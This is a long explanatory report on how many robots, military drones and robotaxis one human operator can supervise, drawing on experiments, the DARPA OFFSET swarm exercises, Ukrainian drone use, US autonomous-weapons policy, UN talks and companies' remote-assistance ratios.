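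An estimate of interaction time that starts when the operator types a command omits most of the time spent understanding the situation. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz therefore obtained separate times for understanding the situation and for intervening when assessing whether one person could supervise several self-driving vehicles.

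### Knowing when to intervene

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps people choose the right moment to step in. Twenty-seven people each watched recordings of one simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. They could step in once per system by sending the robot somewhere new. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover.

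The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. More experienced people waited longer to see whether the robot would recover by itself, and their interventions helped it explore more of the tunnels. After a novice intervened, the robot did no better than it would have done alone. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the most experienced group (6.8) and well above the intermediate group (4.2).

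Unnecessary interventions matter more when one person supervises several robots, because they take time that another robot may need. A novice with ten robots could plausibly be busy all day without improving the results much, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

In one tunnel system, the robot mistakenly chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. It kept moving, so it didn't look stuck, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to request help, but a robot won't do that if it doesn't detect its mistake.

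The most experienced group had only five people. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as coming from 108 different people, when each person made four. This can make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

### Several operators sharing machines

Whetten and colleagues had people search for bombs and mines with simulated robots, either alone or in pairs. With 14 robots, one person found an average of 28 mines in 20 minutes, and a pair found 30.5, only 9% more. The researchers attribute the small gain to the task, because most of the mines were near building entrances and the rest were harder to find.

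Members of the pairs reported 27% less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Their spare attention barely affected the number of mines found, but it could be valuable in an emergency.

Pairs in which one person took charge of most of the mine-clearing robots found more mines. The correlation was strong, at 0.89, but only eight pairs did this version of the task, and better pairs may have been more likely to divide the work. There was no similar link for bombs.

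Porat and colleagues compared one operator controlling all the drones with a team that had one person per drone. Their task was to watch a building and report vehicles entering and leaving. With two drones, the team missed about as many vehicles as the lone operator and found the work almost boring. With three, the team missed 1% of vehicles and the lone operator 3%, although the lone operator had extra software tools. But 25% of the team's reports were duplicates, compared with 8% of the lone operator's. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with 3.5 minutes for the lone operator.

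A team of four with four drones talked constantly and made many duplicate reports. None of the teams had the lone operator's tools or clear rules for working together, so a well-organised team might do much better. Porat and colleagues later designed a display that showed operators which drone had the best view of their target, to help them hand drones over to each other.

Sharing can also mean several people operating one machine. In another of Porat and colleagues' experiments, two people controlled one slow ground robot along a border fence, one driving and the other watching the fence. The pair missed 2% of hazards on the fence, compared with 5% for a person doing both jobs alone. They also identified hazards in three seconds instead of nine, but then lost time because the person watching had to tell the driver to stop. Only six people took part in the two-person version and three in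 the one-person version, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Porat and colleagues quote the engineering psychologist John Senders, who argued that the ratio becomes irrelevant once a team works as one flexible system. His argument probably goes too far, since an employer still has to decide how many people to put on a shift, but it explains why a limit measured on one person can't simply be multiplied by the size of the team.

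### Ten machines or a hundred

These experiments mostly found limits of 3 to 17 machines per operator, yet one person has directed about 100 robots in a military field exercise. These results are compatible because the operators were doing different jobs. FleetScape's pilots had to keep track of each drone and rescue it if necessary. A swarm operator gives orders to whole groups, so someone commanding 120 robots in six groups has only six units to direct.

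Porat and colleagues tested a small version of this by linking two drones. The operator controlled one camera, and the second drone positioned itself to match. Operators kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% with a single drone. Two linked drones were easier to use than three with separate tasks.

Group commands reduce the work of giving orders more than the work of watching, though. Kaduk and colleagues' participants had one button that made all the robots turn at once, so each command took the same effort with 15 robots as with one. The task still felt harder as the number of robots grew.

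Commanding robots as a swarm also doesn't help with individual breakdowns. If each of the 120 robots fails once an hour and needs one minute of help, failures alone would occupy two operators full-time. One person can command the swarm only if someone else handles the failures or the mission can continue without the failed robots. A military commander may accept losing a few cheap drones, but a robotaxi company can't abandon a car with a passenger inside.

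Two of the pilots in *FleetScape* suggested controlling drones in groups, for example by the building they were inspecting. *FleetScape* supports the idea but notes that group control is hard without accounting for each drone's condition, because a group that seems to be on schedule may include a drone with an almost empty battery.

### What short experiments miss

FleetScape's sessions lasted seven minutes, and Kaduk and colleagues' longest trials lasted five. People can concentrate for that long on work that would exhaust them over a full shift. Porat and colleagues' operators found checking five drones by hand exhausting in less than an hour.

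Many of the groups were also very small. With six pilots, one unusually good or bad performance can noticeably change the average. Researchers often measure workload by asking people how hard they worked. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski found that 18 of the 22 reviewed experiments that measured workload used the same questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. They caution that such questionnaires may not be very sensitive to changes in the task.

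*FleetScape* notes that its pilots may also have felt less at risk in a simulator than they would with real aircraft. They might therefore have been willing to supervise more simulated drones than real ones over a busy street. Real radio delays and poor video would probably also make each intervention take longer.

Failures are much more common in experiments than in most real jobs, because researchers can't wait weeks for one. Porat and colleagues' ground-robot trial had 100 events in about an hour. A drone vanished in each of Hunt and colleagues' clips, and Jiang and colleagues' robot got into trouble in every tunnel system. People who know something is about to go wrong are likely to watch for it. They also have less chance to develop the trust that comes from months without a fault.

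The experiments therefore probably overestimate how well people monitor machines that rarely fail. But they could underestimate how many robots one person can supervise when the robots request help, because an operator who struggles with ten robots in a simulator might manage many more if each one needed help only once a day.

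## Military drones: field exercises and service

The best-known US armed drones need two operators each. The MQ-9 Reaper can circle over an area for many hours, film it and fire missiles. The US Air Force's fact sheet lists a basic crew of a pilot, who also commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and guides the weapons. The older MQ-1 Predator needed the same crew, so both have a supervision ratio of 0.5 aircraft per operator on duty.

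Many more people support the crew. In 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported an Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the much larger Global Hawk took 300. These totals cover several shifts, so fewer people were on duty at any moment. But even removing the two-person crew would have reduced the staff only slightly.

In the 2000s, the Air Force tried "multi-aircraft control", in which one pilot at a special ground station flew up to four Predators. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight. The number of aircraft per crew member therefore rose only from 0.5 to 0.8. The Air Force used the arrangement on some real patrols, but it never became the normal way to fly. A pilot can leave three aircraft circling while attending to a fourth, but this doesn't work when two of them are about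 to fire.

### Choosing a play

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried for far more robots per person, using small, cheap robots. Its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) held exercises in mock towns at military training sites. Two teams of contractors each built a swarm, and both took part in the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

The team led by Raytheon BBN hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles. It ended up with 44 small wheeled robots and 139 multi-rotor drones, 183 in total, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). They were commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each, some with extra sensors and computers.

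One person, the "swarm commander", directed the vehicles through a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the town. Before the mission, the team built a plan from ready-made "tactics", such as searching or surrounding a building. The commander then loaded the plan and triggered its phases, without steering the vehicles. The commander could also order a new tactic by pointing at a building and picking from a menu. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the computer scientist Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football and making small adjustments to it.

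Brown and Adams describe how a commander can send five drones to search a building with one command. Software called the dispatcher looks for the nearest free drones with the right cameras, then assigns four with forward-facing cameras to the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera to the roof. Each drone takes off, climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. At the building, it descends to look for targets, and afterwards it flies back to where it started. The commander should not have to step in again unless something goes wrong.

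The drones quite often got in each other's way, because their satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres and they all took off from and returned to the same small area. A drone that couldn't find a clear path hovered and tried again, using up its battery. If it stayed stuck, the commander could order a "nudge", which moved it a set distance before it planned a new route.

### Overloaded often, but briefly

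For *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commanders' workload at Fort Campbell. They answer the title's question with an emphatic yes. They write that workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, but report that only about 3% of readings showed overload.

The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate mental, physical, speaking and listening workload. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload to produce an overall score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload.

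Over 12 shifts, the software produced 12,181 usable readings, or nearly 17 hours' worth. Of these, 377 showed overload and none showed underload. That is 3.1% of the readings, or about 31 minutes. (Adams and colleagues print 3.19%, which is what one gets by dividing the overload readings by the normal ones instead of by the total.)

Those 31 minutes were spread across 8 of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The commanders therefore became overloaded on most shifts but usually recovered quickly. This is consistent with both descriptions, since "frequently" refers to how often overload happened and 3% to its total duration.

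Some periods were much harder than average. On 16 November, the team wanted to show important visitors as many moving vehicles as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the readings showed overload. The commander had rated his or her own stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the start.

The vehicle counts below come from the briefings before each shift, and the percentages are calculated from the published readings.

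| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Readings showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m., indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 6 p.m., indoors | 17, then 93 simulated | 0% |
| 13th | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16th, with visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | varied, up to 118 real | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m., two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (one commander measured) |

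The number of vehicles seems to have affected commanders' workload less than other things did. The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 simulated vehicles, while the same commander had no overload three hours later with up to 93. The shifts differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that fleet size is irrelevant.

The commanders attributed their fatigue to picking out individual vehicles. A tactic took little effort when they could trust the dispatcher to choose the vehicles. Otherwise, they had to check vehicles one by one until they had found enough, which removed the advantage of group commands. On one shift, the dispatcher could assign both real and simulated drones, but the commander had to launch only simulated ones. A mistake could have sent a real drone up among the safety crew.

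### How far to trust the workload scores

Commanding a swarm through a headset is mostly visual work, but visual workload was the one component the researchers couldn't measure, because no eye tracker fitted the headset. They instead used an average value from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. The workload score could therefore have failed to show that a commander was visually overloaded if the other components were low.

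The software also appears to have overestimated workload at times, because stress raises the heart rate and the software mistook some stress for physical effort. The commanders, asked every ten minutes, generally rated their own workload lower than the software did. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones. The 3% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

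A commander with a normal workload may still not know what is going on. One commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

On 17 November, gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the mobile network connecting the swarm kept failing. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle. Later that shift, the headset stopped receiving position updates just after a launch. Some of the older drones then started to fall, probably because of the wind, and the commander could not order them home until the updates came back.

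Both problems caused correlated demand, but more commanders wouldn't have helped much, since none of them could have reached the vehicles.

The study also had only two commanders. Both had helped build the system, had worked on the project since 2017, and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so they were close to the best case. A soldier with a few weeks' training might do much worse, especially when something breaks.

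### How many robots, and how many people

The claim that one person supervised 100 robots depends on counting simulated vehicles. On the day visitors came, the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. The figures of 74 and 103 count the different vehicles used over time, and fewer were active at once. On 17 November, one commander did have more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

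Oregon State University's article gives a higher number, up to 250 vehicles deployed at once. The team owned only 183, so these can't all have been real vehicles in this team's swarm. The number might include simulated ones.

A lone commander also wasn't the only person at work. Adams and colleagues mention:

- safety spotters in the field;
- people who changed drone batteries and looked after the hardware;
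- someone to set up the dispatcher in another room;
- a team leader who asked the commander for information and gave instructions;
- a person who walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones knocked out of the game.

They give no headcount. If only ten people did these jobs, 91 real vehicles would come to about eight per person on site. Changing batteries alone took a lot of labour. A drone could fly for 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping 80 in the air continuously would take four to eight fresh batteries a minute. The team avoided this pace by letting many of the drones land and changing their batteries in batches.

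On the last shift, both commanders worked at once and split the town between them. One found this easier than working alone, but the other found it harder because they had to talk more and it wasn't always clear whose orders had caused something near the boundary. This shift had the most vehicles, but it didn't have the highest ratio of vehicles to commanders, because two commanders shared 140 real vehicles, or at most 70 each.

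The targets were artificial as well. DARPA represented enemies, civilians and bombs with printed square markers, similar to QR codes, that cameras can recognise easily. When a drone read a marker, the software looked up its meaning and put the matching icon on the commander's map, so nobody had to judge from an unclear image whether a person was armed.

The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. In the laboratory, experienced drone operators who had to use the cameras struggled with more than three drones. A swarm commander who had to confirm each target by eye would probably face a similar limit, however good the menus were. OFFSET showed that one trained person can send a large swarm around a town and keep it busy, but it didn't test whether one person can make a hundred sound decisions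 about whom to attack.

### The second team and CODE

Northrop Grumman led the second OFFSET team. Its paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, reports that in November 2021 one user controlled 174 physical vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is the higher of the two teams' figures. The system used gestures that worked on laptops, touchscreens and headsets. Its vehicles also passed messages directly to one another, so they didn't all depend on a single base station like the Raytheon team's vehicles.

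The company's paper lists five staff roles, with the commander and the operator as separate people, so the "one user" gave the swarm its orders but was not solely responsible for the mission. The ratio of 174 vehicles per operator is accurate but excludes the rest of the team. An earlier project under the same DARPA manager flew 50 drones with a team of two, or 25 per operator.

DARPA's CODE programme ("Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment") was about what drones should do when they lose contact with their operator. In trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, DARPA flew six real drones at a time and added up to 14 simulated ones. A mission commander supervised them at first. When the testers cut communications, the drones shared information among themselves, divided the remaining tasks and continued with their existing plan. According to DARPA, they also responded to unexpected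 threats.

OFFSET cut the interaction time per vehicle, while CODE lengthened neglect time. But an operator can't supervise a drone that has lost its link and controls it only through instructions given beforehand, so counting it towards the operator's ratio is misleading.

Larger teams have been run in simulation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft and checks important actions against fixed limits before carrying them out. However, simulation doesn't expose aircraft to the real weather, radio and hardware problems that caused most of OFFSET's worst hours.

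### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, most small attack drones have needed at least one person each. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 117 drones used in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, had a corresponding number of operators, or one drone per operator.

The most common kind of autonomy there covers the last stretch of an attack. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks onto it. Software then follows the target in the image and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukrainian units have used this in combat. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those percentages are best treated as claims, because nobody has published the trials behind them.

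A person still chooses the target but may lose the chance to change their mind. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

Final guidance barely increases the number of drones one pilot can supervise. Suppose a flight lasts 15 minutes and the software flies the last 30 seconds. The pilot is busy for 14.5 minutes, so the fan-out formula gives 15/14.5, or about 1.03 drones per pilot. The value of final guidance is that the same number of pilots can hit more targets.

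Small groups of cooperating drones come closer to a real increase in the number of drones per person. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from a company called Swarmer in combat more than 100 times. A typical group had one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People set the target area, and the drones determined among themselves when each should strike. A team of three (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) did what would otherwise have taken nine people.

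That is three drones per drone operator, but only one per person in the team. Without the software, the ratio would have been one drone for every three people, so the software tripled the number of drones per person. Even with the software, the ratio was tiny compared with OFFSET's. The company had tested larger groups and talked of swarms of more than 100, but the groups it had used in combat were much smaller.

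Unlike OFFSET's commanders, these teams worked against an enemy that was jamming their radios and trying to kill them. A low ratio in combat is probably better evidence of what soldiers can rely on than a high one in an exercise. But an army may keep its groups small because it is short of drones or good software, so a low ratio isn't evidence of an upper limit.

### Drones that follow a fighter pilot

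The US Air Force is also developing "collaborative combat aircraft", jet-powered drones meant to fly with crewed fighters. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of two drones per fighter. This was an assumption he used to estimate how many drones to buy, not a result.

In June 2025, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in a training scenario over Florida. The first two prototypes built for the programme itself, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October. At the end of 2025, the Air Force had not yet put the new aircraft into service.

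Two is far fewer than 174, but the pilot is also flying a fighter and may have to stop watching the drones entirely if someone shoots. The drones are also fast and expensive, and can't land just anywhere and wait. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when the drones use weapons. That person would be busy with several other things, so the time available for the decision matters as much as the number of drones.

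The Pentagon has been reorganising its work on unmanned systems. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for these systems who would report directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October, he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By early December, an internal memo had set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These steps show that the department wants more autonomous weapons, but they don't show how many one person can direct.

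### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. By that definition, a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot has locked onto is semi-autonomous.

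The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

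The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a human in the loop, or set a maximum number of weapons per operator. "Appropriate" judgment could mean approving each strike or deciding in advance where and when a weapon may find and attack targets by itself. A commander could in principle launch a hundred autonomous drones under the directive, provided the system had passed its reviews.

The 2023 text seems to have still been in force in mid-2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions, and described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

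In April 2026, the military revised a separate document, its doctrine on how it selects targets, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions. The new chapter describes a future in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and acknowledges that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems with relying on AI, but doesn't set out the ethical rules it calls for.

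A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, while the new chapter is about what might come later, so both can be true. But the official's assurance is stronger than anything in Directive 3000.09.

Operators who monitored actions instead of initiating them would also be more likely to trust the system too much, as people did in experiments. US Patriot missile crews were supervising a highly automated system when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A person monitoring more weapons, each acting faster, would be less likely to veto a mistaken attack in time.

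### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Those duties are hard to fulfil without that knowledge.

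Countries have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report set out elements for a possible agreement but did not settle whether that agreement would be legally binding.

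The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for one year of negotiations on a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants the ban to cover weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. A supervision ratio could matter for the second category, because an operator with too many weapons to follow may not meaningfully control them.

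The meeting ended in the early hours of 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, but not the mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that campaigners wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

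LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the UN talks to prevent stricter limits on autonomous weapons and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a treaty. Ukraine was among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, even though its forces depend heavily on drones. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries were able to block the negotiating mandate and could block a binding treaty in 2028.

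## Robotaxis and driverless trucks: what companies and regulators report

Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver. They run every day on public roads, so their record is much longer than that of any military exercise. By February 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator, was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. But the companies choose what to publish, and they have published little about the people who help the cars remotely. The few known ratios of cars to remote staff come mostly from earnings calls, press statements and letters to politicians.

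### From a safety driver to a shared team

Companies usually start with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who watches the road and takes over if the software fails. Each driver continuously monitors one vehicle, a ratio of 1. Waymo still used safety drivers in Philadelphia in October 2026, more than a year after it began testing there, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026). In Atlanta and Dallas, testing lasted 14 to 15 months before driverless service began.

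Passers-by can't always tell whether a car still has a driver. In September, a Philadelphia woman photographed a Waymo that seemed to have nobody in the front seat, and state officials told the company to investigate. Waymo reviewed about two dozen occasions when its cars had been near the junction in the photo and found that a driver had been in the car each time.

Some companies add a stage in between. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it first put an employee in the front passenger seat. In California, a human drives each car and remote operators serve as backup, according to Electrek's account of Tesla's filing there. Those cars have a ratio of 1, not counting the remote staff.

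When a company takes the employee out of the car, the number of cars per person can immediately rise from 1 to 10 or more with the same software, because the job usually changes from monitoring continuously to helping on request.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first large robotaxi company whose remote staffing became public. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that a car opened a remote session every 4 to 5 miles on average, and that the company had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Both staffing figures can be right, because the newspaper counted all operations staff.

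Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, added that remote sessions took up 2% to 4% of driving time. At 3%, sessions from 15 to 20 cars would take up 45% to 60% of one assistant's time. The real workload was probably lighter, since Vogt also said that the cars resolved many sessions before a human looked. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so these figures are out of date, but they are still unusually useful because Cruise disclosed both a ratio and how often its cars requested help.

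### What happens when a car asks for help

Much of what is known about current practice comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. One of the companies, Aurora, runs driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialists respond when a truck sends a request for advice, for example at an unusual road closure.

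When a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power, its software treats the junction as a four-way stop. But the car may first send a human agent a request to confirm that it can go, as Waymo (2026) explained to California's utilities regulator. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that kind of question.

What remote staff can see and hear depends on the company. At Zoox, which Amazon owns, they see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see the software's planned actions. Motional's remote staff can use the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

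The simplest answer an agent can give a car is yes or no. Waymo's agents also check whether someone is still in a car or whether it needs cleaning, and they can suggest a path around an obstacle. A Motional agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pickup area. Waymo's agents answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, then take the next request from any car.

The car then checks the advice against its current sensor data, and can reject it or wait. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's software can also adjust a suggestion before carrying it out.

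This check works best when the advice would lead to a collision that the car can detect. It protects less when the car asked for help because it couldn't interpret the scene and the agent misreads the scene too. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

If nobody answers its request for help in time, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. At dark traffic lights, however, the cars are designed to wait for confirmation, so some blocked junctions during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, when too many sent requests at once.

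### Advice and remote driving

Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly, which the other companies rule out or nearly rule out. Like the other companies' operators, they mostly give advice, and their software connects them only to cars in the help queue. If nothing else works, an operator can take direct control of a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, this lets the company move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

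Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this could count as remote driving if the prompt bypasses the car's own planning, but Waymo's description doesn't make clear whether it does. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

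While driving a car remotely, an operator can handle only that car, however many they normally help. Delay also becomes more dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than 5 metres at 40 mph. Tesla's speed cap keeps that distance short, but a metre still matters when a pedestrian is next to the car.

Aurora sees a security advantage in having no remote driving. Its trucks don't accept steering, braking or accelerator commands from a distance, so a hacker who broke into the remote system couldn't use it to drive a truck. The disadvantage is that someone may have to go out and fetch a truck if remote advice doesn't solve its problem.

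### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to say how many remote staff the company had, Futurism reported. Later that month, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave a figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

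3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents = about 43 cars per agent

Waymo didn't publish this ratio itself. In the letter that contains both numbers, it lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, so its internal ratios may be different.

The 43 is flattering because it includes parked cars, which seldom need advice. Waymo's mileage of more than four million miles a week gives a better idea of how much driving each agent supports:

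70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 340 miles per agent-hour

If a working car averages 15 to 20 miles an hour, including stops, 17 to 23 cars would cover 340 miles in an hour. Waymo doesn't publish its average speed, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that each agent supports about half as many moving cars as the headline ratio implies. Each agent will support more cars on a busy evening unless Waymo adds staff. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

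The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer than 70 are free to answer routine questions. The total appears to leave out the separate Rider Support staff who talk to passengers.

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, Waymo needs 294 full-time agents to cover that, or about one for every 10 cars. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* mistakenly reported in September 2026 that Waymo employed only 70 agents. It also reported that each Waymo depot has about 70 workers, who park, charge, repair and clean the cars. These workers may do most of the labour that replaces the taxi driver.

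Waymo's fleet has since grown by about half. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports two software recalls late in the year, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer agent count. If 70 agents are still on duty, the ratio is now 64 vehicles per agent. Waymo would need about 105 agents to keep it at 43. Either could be the case, so the figure of 43 is best quoted with its date.

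Even miles per agent-hour can change for reasons unrelated to the agents. Cars drive faster on freeways than on city streets, so California's freeway ban has probably lowered Waymo's figure there.

### WeRide, Pony.ai, Baidu and the trucks

On its March 2026 earnings call, the Chinese company WeRide reported the fastest rise, from 10 vehicles per remote assistant in 2024 to 40 by the end of 2025 (WeRide, 2026). The figure appears to apply to its Chinese operation, which had more than 800 robotaxis in commercial service and testing. At 40 vehicles each, about 20 assistants would cover all of them.

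WeRide presented the change to investors as a saving, which gave it a reason to choose the most favourable count. It didn't explain whether the figure of 40 covers all its cars or only those on the road. Its finance chief, Jennifer Li, credited better simulation for some of the reduced need for help.

WeRide's assistants may each support far less driving than Waymo's, even though the two companies report similar numbers of cars per assistant (40 and 43). WeRide's cars average 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres each. If the ratio counts every car and holds around the clock, one assistant supports 3,000 kilometres of paid trips a day, or about 78 miles of driving each hour. Doubling that to allow for empty driving still gives less than half of Waymo's 340 miles. The gap would be smaller if WeRide's cars operate for only part of the day.

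WeRide's numbers are much lower abroad. On its call for the third quarter of 2025, WeRide (2025) described a ratio of 10 as a medium-term aim for Abu Dhabi. For Saudi Arabia, Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, reports 3 cars per operator, citing a newsletter that had followed the March call. WeRide also kept a safety officer in each car during its pilot in Riyadh. Three cars with an officer each and one shared remote operator would need four people, or 0.75 cars per person.

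The same company can report 40 vehicles per operator in one country and 3 in another. Local rules, unfamiliar roads and small fleets probably explain more of the difference than the software does. Small fleets lower the ratio because one operator has to be on duty even if a city has only three cars.

Elektroniktidningen reports 20 vehicles per operator for Pony.ai, another Chinese company, again citing the newsletter's account of an earnings call. Press reports in 2024 gave about 3 vehicles per operator for Baidu's Apollo Go. That figure matches the limit in Chinese guidance at the time, so it may reflect the rule more than what the cars could do. It is also more than a year older than WeRide's figure of 40.

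| Company | Vehicles per operator | Date and place | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 15 to 20 | November 2023, US | company statement |
| Waymo | about 43 | February 2026, worldwide | division of Waymo's fleet by its agents on duty |
| WeRide | 10, then 40 | 2024 and end of 2025, China | WeRide earnings call |
| WeRide | 3 | early 2026, Saudi Arabia | Elektroniktidningen, second-hand |
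| Pony.ai | 20 | early 2026 | Elektroniktidningen, second-hand |
| Baidu | about 3 | 2024, China | press reports |
| Tesla, Aurora | not disclosed | 2026, US | letters to Markey |

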